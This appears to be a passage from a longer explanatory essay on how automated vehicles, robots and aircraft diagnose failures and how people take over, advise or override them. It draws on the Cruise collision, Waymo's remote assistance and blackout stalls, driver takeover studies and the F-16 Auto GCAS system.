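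After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to a failure before finding its cause. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. Another reading suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Under the old procedures, operators had to identify the accident before they could look up the response. The newer ones start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators can keep the core cool before they know which valve or pipe has failed.

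That approach needs an action that is safe whatever the cause, and sometimes there is no obvious one. After a collision, for example, pulling over protects a car's passengers from the traffic behind but endangers anyone trapped underneath.

### How a machine narrows down the causes

The simplest method is to check preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can work. To land, the air taxi needs a clear pad, a reliable position and a low enough speed. The software checks each condition and reports any that don't hold. Such a list can be incomplete. *RAIDER* (Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà, 2025) describes a robot that has to put a mug in a coffee machine. The usual list for "place" includes that the robot is holding the mug, but not that the machine is empty.

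Software can also compare what it observes with what each possible fault would produce. For the air taxi, this goes as follows:

1. The designers list the faults they can think of.
2. For each fault, they work out which measurements would disagree. This gives every fault a pattern.
3. In flight, the software calculates the actual disagreements.
4. It keeps the faults whose pattern matches and discards the rest.

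| Fault | GPS and lidar | GPS and inertial unit | Lidar and inertial unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS only | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar only | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Inertial unit only | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Lidar error that has spread to the inertial unit | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The top and bottom rows are identical, so the copilot cannot use these three positions to distinguish a GPS fault from a lidar error that has spread. Those are the two causes that require different landings, so the copilot needs another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

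A fault tree helps to find the cause of a failure. It starts from the failure and branches into possible causes, each of which suggests a check. In Das and colleagues' tree for a household robot, "could not detect the object" branches into "the object isn't there" and "something is hiding it". The robot's software registers the same failed action in both cases, so somebody has to look behind anything that could be hiding the object.

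Probabilistic methods allow for inconclusive checks by giving each possible cause a probability and revising it as evidence comes in. Some, such as particle filters, track many possible histories of the machine at once and drop those whose predictions keep failing. Das and colleagues point out that researchers had built most of these methods for robots that repair themselves or for experts looking for a bug, and had paid little attention to ordinary users with a stuck robot.

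### What the pilot can add

The copilot can use probabilities to weigh the two causes that share a pattern. (All the figures here are invented.) At this landing pad, buildings distort GPS on 1 approach in 20, and a lidar error spreads to the inertial unit on 1 approach in 100. GPS is therefore five times as likely to be at fault. But the receiver also rates its own signal, and at the moment it rates it as good. It does this on 30% of the approaches where GPS is distorted and on 90% of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

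5 × 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 1.7

The odds are still 1.7 to 1 against GPS, so a copilot working alone would recommend the lidar position.

Now the pilot looks down. The lidar position puts the aircraft over the river, the GPS position puts it over the car park, and the pilot reports a car park. Pilots in a hurry make mistakes, so assume that they would report this 5% of the time if GPS were wrong and 90% of the time if the lidar were:

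1.7 × 0.05 / 0.90 ≈ 0.09

The odds are now about 11 to 1 that the lidar is at fault. A single glance from the pilot outweighed all the copilot's evidence because the pilot's eyes don't share a source of error with any of the sensors.

The value of a pilot's agreement depends largely on how the copilot asks for it. "River or car park below?" gets an independent observation, whereas "GPS unreliable, use lidar. Agree?" invites the pilot to look for the river, which would support the recommendation. Suppose that pilots who have just read the recommendation confirm it 98% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.6. If pilots instead give their own view first, and it matches the copilot's 95% of the time when the copilot is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a match multiplies the odds by 9.5,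 although a log file would record both kinds of agreement as "pilot concurred".

Pilots can also add causes to the machine's list. They may have felt a thump or heard a controller mention GPS interference, or they may know that a mechanic replaced the scanner yesterday. They can also run tests. Climbing away is the safe action, and it is also a fairly good diagnostic test. If the buildings are distorting GPS, the disagreement should shrink as the aircraft rises above the roofs, while a lidar error that has already spread will probably persist.

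### Explaining a failure to someone who is not an expert

Das and colleagues were early to ask what a stuck robot should tell an ordinary user. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, each with one correct remedy: the object was out of reach, too close to other objects, missing, or hidden, or the robot was lost or had a motor control fault.

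They recruited 80 people online and dropped ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help, which left 70 in five groups of 13 to 15. Everyone watched three successful runs and then tried to diagnose six failures with no explanation. Twelve more failures followed. One group still got no explanation, and the others got one of four kinds:

- the failed action ("Robot could not find the object");
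- the failed action with its context (the object is hidden from view);
- the failed action with recent history (the robot had finished scanning the area);
- the failed action with both.

Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved at naming the cause and choosing the remedy. Explanations with context helped people name the cause better than explanations without context or no explanation at all. Explanations with recent history also helped more than no explanation. Combining context and history worked best overall. The combination was especially useful for internal faults, which aren't visible in the scene, so that a lost robot looks much like one with a faulty motor controller.

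The results for remedies were weaker. People who got context chose better remedies than those who got nothing, but the overall effect of context narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The same team had found a clearer benefit in an earlier experiment with 45 people in three groups, reported in *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020). People who got context chose the right remedy significantly more often than either of the other groups. Together, the two experiments make it likely that context helps people fix a robot as well as understand it, though it is hard to judge how much it helps from groups of about 15.

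The team had written these explanations by hand. It then trained a neural network in the kitchen setting to produce them from the robot's internal state, and tested it in a simulated office. Ten versions of the network gave correct explanations 82% of the time on average. They had difficulty distinguishing "too far away" from "too close to other objects", which require different remedies.

In a second study with 41 people, the generated explanations did about as well as the handwritten ones. But the team had picked the best of the ten networks by its performance on the same 12 office scenes it showed participants, which biases the result in the network's favor. Groups of 12 to 15 people are also too small to establish that two kinds of explanation are equally good.

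Participants in both studies saw their score after every answer and had no patient or passenger waiting. They faced only the six listed faults, so the explanations were never tested on an unforeseen cause.

### Language models that look for the cause

RAIDER, built by Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues, goes somewhat beyond a fixed list by using a large language model to decide what to check. When a person asks the robot to pick up the clean utensil to the left of the microwave, RAIDER first identifies the object they mean. It then generates questions about what could prevent the task, and calls software tools that measure distances, check whether a door is open, or report what the robot is holding. If there is a problem, RAIDER names and explains it. A separate program checks for calls to tools that don't exist and for conclusions reached before the tools have returned results.

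In 260 simulated household cases, RAIDER explained the situation correctly 88.8% of the time and took 4.5 seconds on average. The next best method, which gave the language model a description of the whole scene, was correct 76.2% of the time. Nearly half of RAIDER's errors (47%) came from checks it never made, such as whether one object was blocking another. In another 26%, it had all the facts but drew the wrong conclusion. These percentages are consistent with a total of 19 failures, so each represents only a handful of cases. The simulator also gave the tools true information about the objects, whereas a real camera would introduce errors.

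Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues then had a language model turn the explanations into recovery plans, which could include asking a person for help. When the model was given only the explanation, 85% of its plans were valid. Adding a full description of the scene lowered this to 69%, so irrelevant detail seems to distract language models as well as pilots. The team tested the planning only on cases that RAIDER had explained correctly. If RAIDER's 88.8% rate of correct explanations and the 85.1% rate of valid plans both held over a whole run, about 76% of problems would end in a valid plan.

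In RAIDER, the person mostly answers questions. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also lets the person dispute the diagnosis. It uses a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for where they differ from what the user believes. The object may be missing from the robot's database, the robot may not have detected it in this room or been trained for the action, or the records may show that a precondition is unmet. If the robot reports that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes its record.

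Besch and colleagues ran 40 recorded episodes three times each on a simulated copy of the robot. Explanations of missing objects were right every time, explanations of unmet preconditions were right 79% of the time, and suggestions for recovery were right 78% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a shopping bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92%. A team member and the same language model that produced the answers both marked them. Their marks agreed closely, but an outside judge would have been better.

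No user study has yet tested either system, and letting users overrule the robot carries a risk that accuracy figures don't measure. When the dispute is about a precondition, the software replaces its belief with the user's. That works if the robot has misread a microwave door, but if the user is mistaken, a false record replaces a correct one and no disagreement is left to reveal the error. In the air taxi, the same rule would let a pilot who misread the ground remove the last sign of trouble.

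Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) show in *RFM-HRI* how people react when a machine in a medical setting fails without explanation. They built a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment, and had 41 people, 12 of them clinicians, fetch items from it. A hidden operator made the cart give incomplete instructions, answer late, fail to understand the request, or light up the wrong drawer. In 153 failed trials, confusion was the most common reaction (31%), followed by annoyance. As the failures were repeated, people became less confused and more frustrated.

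People overwhelmingly wanted the cart to recover by speaking, though about half of the samples came from a survey that offered no other choice. Batra and colleagues recorded feelings and preferences but did not test whether anyone worked out what had gone wrong. Still, a cart that can recognise confusion on a nurse's face could respond by offering an explanation without being asked.

### Diagnostic aids for trained operators

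Professional crews work with known equipment and written procedures, so a diagnostic aid can give them far more specific diagnoses than a household robot could give its users. It can also be right for so long that people stop checking it. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied this in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something failed, an aid named the fault and recommended a repair. The 24 participants could call up the readings needed to verify the diagnosis, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

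Participants generally opened fewer readings than a full check required, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. People whose training had included a few failures of the aid checked more thoroughly. Designers of an air taxi could easily copy this training, because a simulator can produce wrong recommendations on demand.

More checking doesn't prevent every mistake. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that people followed an aid's wrong diagnosis for different reasons. Some skipped part of the check. Others opened the readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them, or looked at them without taking them in. A record of which screens a crew member opened therefore can't prove that the crew member compared the readings with the diagnosis.

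Participants in such experiments usually train for hours rather than years, so an astronaut would know the equipment much better. An astronaut far from Earth would also depend more on the aid, because a radio signal can take many minutes to reach mission control.

### The Cruise collision

A wrong diagnosis does the most damage when it is plausible, because the remedy it suggests is plausible too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired a law firm to examine its dealings with regulators and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise published both firms' findings in January 2024.

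According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that before the crash the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. It then wrongly classified its own collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact but to stay where it was after a frontal one. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports that the software had also lost track of where the woman was. It was wrong about the taxi's position too, so it did not register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

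Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the published investigation and notes that the taxi's sensors picked up signs of a person under the car. The software could not recognise that situation, and the car moved before Cruise's remote staff could assess what had happened.

The diagnosis of a side impact also didn't explain why the pedestrian the software had been tracking directly ahead disappeared at the moment of impact. A simple rule would have caught this contradiction by keeping the car in place after any collision until the software or a person could locate everyone it had been tracking. The car could follow this rule without the right diagnosis, as long as the software or a person recognized that the current one was incomplete.

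The taxi stopped again because of a second wrong diagnosis. It could have moved up to 100 feet, according to the law firm's report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars*. It went only 20 because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software read as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and the wheel was on the woman's leg. Stopping was the correct action, but anyone who judged the software by that alone would have overrated it.

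Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the defect could make the system try to pull over after some collisions when it should have remained stationary. The recall corrects the response to one kind of misread crash, but cars will meet other kinds that nobody has listed.

### Whether people catch a wrong explanation

Adding a person helps only if they can tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, and people misread machines even when nobody misleads them. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. In one video, it threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table, and 42% of the people who saw this called it a success. Viewers also tended to describe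 other failures as physical difficulty in moving the bottle, including some where the robot had reached for the wrong object. Someone who thinks the grip is weak will push the bottle closer, which doesn't help if the robot has mistaken a stapler for a bottle.

A confident machine explanation makes the person's task harder. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model.

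Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a chest X-ray with the areas behind the prediction highlighted. For the biased models, the highlights often fell on parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which gave an alert reader a chance to notice the bad reasoning. The clinicians had as much time as they wanted, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was only slightly less than the fall among clinicians who saw no explanation, and the difference could have been due to chance.

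Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch, as a highlighted path does in a hard maze. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people skipped it and accepted the answer.

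This probably explains the clinicians as well. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output, but a doctor still has to decide what the patch means. Das and colleagues' explanation, "hidden from view", is better because the user can walk over and look. However, none of their participants received a deliberately false explanation, so the results can't show how many people would have walked over.

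For the air taxi, "GPS unreliable: signal reflections likely" is a plausible reason, but the pilot cannot test it. "Use lidar: river should be directly below" takes no longer to read, and the pilot can check it by glancing down.

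## Taking over, redirecting or stopping the system in time

The air taxi can keep descending even when the pilot knows that the lidar position is wrong. The pilot could take the controls, tell the copilot what is below, refuse the change of sensor, choose another landing pad, or order a climb to a safe height. Each correction requires something different from the pilot.

| Correction | What the person must be aware of | Skill | Time |
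|---|---|---|---|
| Full takeover: the pilot flies by hand | The whole situation, including what the aircraft was about to do | Manual flying, perhaps in conditions that defeated the machine | The most, because understanding has to come before control |
| Advice the agent may use: "There is a car park below" | The one fact in question | Judging that fact correctly | Seconds to minutes, if the aircraft stays safe while it waits |
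| Veto or stop: the pilot rejects the new sensor | That the action is wrong, though not why | Very little | Little, but the veto must come before the action takes effect |
| New goal or limit: another pad, a lower speed | The conditions ahead | Planning | Usually minutes |
| Switch to a minimal risk condition | That the system cannot safely continue | Almost none | Little for the person, but the vehicle needs time and somewhere safe to go |

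A veto is useful because even a passenger who cannot drive can shout "stop". But it leaves the machine to find a better action, and sometimes there isn't one. The minimal risk condition also depends on the vehicle. A car can usually stop, but an air taxi has to climb clear of the buildings and hold there until it finds an open place to land, which it must do before its battery runs out.

### How much time a correction needs

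The earlier time condition counted from the start of the failure and included the machine's own delays in the time to notice. Separating them gives

T > t(detect) + t(alert) + t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) + t(vehicle)

T is the time from the first detectable sign of trouble to the harm that follows if nobody acts. The first two terms apply to the machine, the next three to the person, and the last to the vehicle.

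T starts at the first detectable sign, which may come well after the fault. If a GPS position drifts by 1 metre a second and the copilot tolerates a gap of 10 metres, ten seconds pass before the copilot treats the drift as an error.

The table splits up the earlier air taxi example, in which the pilot had 20 seconds, and adds two faster responses. All figures are illustrative.

| Step | Pilot diagnoses, then climbs | Pilot climbs at once | Aircraft climbs by itself |
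|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Alert | 1 s | 1 s | – |
| Notice | 1 s | 1 s | – |
| Understand and choose | 11 s | 2 s | – |
| Act | 1 s | 1 s | – |
| Aircraft responds | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Total | 22 s | 13 s | 8 s |

With 20 seconds available, a pilot who climbs at once clears the building with 7 seconds to spare. With between 8 and 13 seconds, only automatic action can prevent a collision, and with less than 8 seconds nothing can. At 15 metres per second, the aircraft is 195 metres from the building at 13 seconds and 120 metres away at 8 seconds.

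After detecting the problem in the 20-second case, the aircraft could leave the decision to the pilot until 6 seconds plus a margin remain, then climb if the pilot has done nothing. This gives the pilot time to diagnose the problem and still protects against a slow diagnosis. But the time remaining is uncertain because the aircraft's position is in doubt. The aircraft would have to assume that the most dangerous of its three positions is correct, so it would sometimes climb unnecessarily.

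### How quickly drivers take over

The table gives a single number for each of the pilot's times, but people vary widely. Most of the evidence comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Nearly all the studies used simulators.

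Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something they had to look at. Age had no consistent effect. Average takeover times ranged from under a second, for braking at a bright red stop sign, to almost 20 seconds, in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

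These figures are easy to misuse because, as the countdown result shows, people take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with 3 seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. An engineer who took 1.14 seconds as the time drivers need would design a car that always rushes them. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

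Takeover times average 2.72 seconds across all these studies, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. They warn against designing for the average, because takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times follow a lognormal distribution (a common skewed shape), about 1 in 80 of these drivers would need more than the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 guarantees in ordinary cases. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the 2019 results, also say that crashes happen to the slow outliers, which an average hides.

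A driver can also take over quickly without being back in control. Liang and colleagues separate the moment when a driver's hands return to the wheel from the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The time drivers take to put their hands back on the wheel changes little between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex, so it is a poor measure of whether they understand what is happening on the road.

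Drivers take even longer to steer steadily again. In *Transition to Manual*, a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed over. The test-track drivers described earlier are the most extreme example of the gap between holding the wheel and controlling the car, because their hands were already on the wheel when they hit the obstacle.

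For real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average from the simulator literature. Much of that difference is probably because the drivers were trained testers who were watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over. In everyday driving, people often take over without any request from the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures the time from the driver's first action to the system disengaging. This is useful for studying drivers who spot trouble themselves, but it can't be compared directly with the time people take to respond to an alarm.

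Liang and colleagues found that takeover outcomes improve as the available time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes far too long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, so giving everyone a very long warning may not solve the problem of slow drivers. Liang and colleagues instead propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This makes sense for a driver who is visibly reading, but the car would have to predict well in advance both the driver's response and when it will reach its own limit. The proposal is a framework and still needs testing.

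### Helping a driverless car from a distance

A driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to take over. When its software can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who gives advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes through a data link. Remote driving needs a constantly fast connection, while remote assistance can tolerate a delay as long as the vehicle stays safe while it waits.

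In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the trucking company Aurora that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. The other companies' letters and their follow-up answers, which *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises, show how much the arrangements differ:

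| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the route or path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Typically 150 ms from US centres and 250 ms from abroad |
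| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. The company told the senator that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Markey's office treats the delays as a serious safety risk and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. When remote staff give advice, though, the connection causes only a small part of the total delay, and moving all the staff to Arizona would save a tenth of a second. A car at 35 mph covers about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in 5 seconds the same car covers 78 metres. A remote person's picture of the road is therefore out of date mainly because people take time to look and decide.

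The delay matters much more when a person drives remotely. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back, so at 300 milliseconds each way, a car going 10 mph rolls about 2.7 metres before it responds to what the operator saw. This may be tolerable on an empty road but not in a narrow alley, where a car is more likely to get stuck and need help.

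Tesla's record fits this worry but can't settle the matter. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin with a remote operator driving and a safety monitor aboard. In July 2025 the operator drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and in January 2026 a car hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which reports an analysis by the website Electrek, put the count at five by October 2026. Two of the newer crashes happened at about 1 mph or less. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company doesn't publish how often its staff take control, and remote drivers are also given cars that are already in trouble.

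None of the seven companies would tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote staff intervene. No US federal standard limits the delay or sets a minimum number of staff. When his office released its findings, it announced plans for a bill on delay, staff location, qualifications and reporting.

Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That can be enough on an ordinary day, when requests arrive independently. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took an assistant 30 seconds, the fleet would send about 50 requests a minute, and 70 assistants could answer 140. But if a shared cause made 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last one would wait about seven minutes. Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, which would shorten the queue.

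### When a stopped car is not safe

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes sent a person a confirmation request first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

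During a December power outage in San Francisco, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the underlying data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been lower. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

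City dispatchers could not get through either. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say what its ratio of remote staff to cars was or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Companies had assured Senator Markey that if a vehicle asks for guidance and gets no answer, it reaches a minimal risk condition. Aurora's trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars would look for a place to pull over. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without the guidance it asked for. The blackout supports the objection. A car waiting at a dark intersection is in little danger itself but can endanger others, and a thousand such cars can block ambulances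 across a city.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum requirement that rules out stopping in a live traffic lane. The definition affects how companies classify their cars. At Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, a vehicle must handle its own failures without a person. Smith thinks a car that pauses in traffic until somebody helps, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the system still relies on a person to take over. He also points out that robotaxis blocked one another, so someone had to work out which car to move first, and answering requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared the streets.

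Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This shortens the queue for human checks because the cars request fewer of them. But the company had added those checks out of caution, and without them safety depends on how well the cars handle the intersections alone.

A car that has just hit someone should still stop in its traffic lane, as the Cruise collision showed. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica at 17 mph or less, it braked and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

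### When the machine corrects the person

Runtime assurance can act when there are only seconds to respond, too few for a person to help. A simple monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it when a safety limit is close. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for such a monitor in a hypothetical test flight, where a neural network flies one aircraft into formation behind another. The paper describes three kinds of override. A filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft safe. A switching monitor replaces the command with a prepared escape manoeuvre and then hands control back. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets a stated condition.

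The monitor cannot simply check whether the aircraft is safe now. An air taxi flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall it has touched nothing, but braking can no longer save it. The monitor therefore tracks the spare distance

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking available. It has to keep h from falling below zero. A filter does this by letting h shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, for example by no more than half its value per second. For this aircraft, the rule sets a cap on acceleration of a × (0.5h/v − 1):

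| Distance to the wall at 15 m/s | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5 m | 60 m | 3 m/s² |
| 67.5 m | 30 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 52.5 m | 15 m | −1.5 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 37.5 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

If the copilot's command is below the cap, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the cap. Engineers can verify a rule this short, whatever the neural network does. But the rule works only if its value for d is accurate, so a monitor that uses the faulty lidar position would let the air taxi fly into the wall.

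Hobbs and colleagues also planned for a safety pilot who can take control at any time. The test aircraft limits experiments to a small part of its physical capability, which leaves the pilot room to recover if an experiment goes wrong. This increases T in the time condition rather than requiring the pilot to act faster.

The best-known runtime assurance system in service corrects the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It protects pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. It works as follows:

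1. It locates the aircraft on a stored map of the terrain.
2. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape manoeuvre now, rolling upright and then pulling up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
3. It compares that path, with a safety margin, to the highest ground ahead.
4. When the path is about to touch the margin, it carries out the manoeuvre.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

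The system is designed to wait until the last moment when its manoeuvre will still work, so it rarely interferes with an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. By a simplified calculation, a one-second roll followed by a 5 g pull uses about 335 metres. A pilot who needs 3 seconds to respond to a warning would lose another 375, so the warning would have to come at more than 700 metres. Fighter pilots deliberately dive below that height, so a system that intervened there would spoil attacks and training runs, and pilots would switch it off. The actual system's designers made doing no harm their first aim, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions.

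The pilot can cancel a recovery by the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with a switch on the control stick. It matters more that the system acts without waiting for consent, because an unconscious pilot can't give it. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed from another aircraft, telling him to recover, but the student couldn't respond. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive.

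By 2019, the system's backers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s, and later counts are higher. These counts depend on judgements about what would otherwise have happened, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The system relies on its terrain map, so it cannot avoid a crane that is missing from the map. Air taxis would also be harder to protect in this way. They fly close to buildings on every normal landing, which makes an emergency harder to distinguish from routine flight, and a 5 g pull-up would be unpleasant for passengers.

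### When the person overrides a machine that was right

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt. These facts are preliminary and come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

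Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' claim that their vehicles reject dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. Overseas staffing can't explain the failure, because the assistant was in Michigan, and delay is an unlikely explanation, because the car was standing still. The problem was more in how the car used the answer. A vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with something it is sure about, but this car had asked because it was unsure, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer.

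Some invented numbers show what a better rule would do. Suppose the car is 90% sure that it sees an active school bus, which is odds of 9 to 1. Assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2% of active buses and correctly answer "No" for 95% of other vehicles. After a "No", the odds are

9 × 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 0.19

or a 16% chance that children are boarding. Even with assistants who are nearly always right, the car should stay put and ask someone else. A mistaken wait costs a minute, and a mistaken departure could kill a child.

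As machines become more reliable, people's harmful interventions matter more relative to their helpful ones. Suppose an air taxi copilot chooses the wrong sensor in 1 landing out of 1,000, and the pilot corrects 80% of these errors. The pilot also overrules a correct choice in 1% of landings, and 5% of those mistakes put the aircraft in danger. In 10,000 landings, the pilot prevents 8 dangerous errors and creates about 5. If the copilot becomes ten times as reliable and the pilot behaves as before, the pilot prevents fewer than 1 dangerous error and still creates about 5.

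This is a reason to change what the pilot can easily do, rather than to remove the pilot. If a pilot in doubt usually climbed away instead of forcing the aircraft onto another sensor, perhaps only 0.5% of mistaken interventions would be dangerous. The pilot would then create about 0.5 dangerous situations and prevent 0.8, even with the better copilot.

### Who prevails in a conflict

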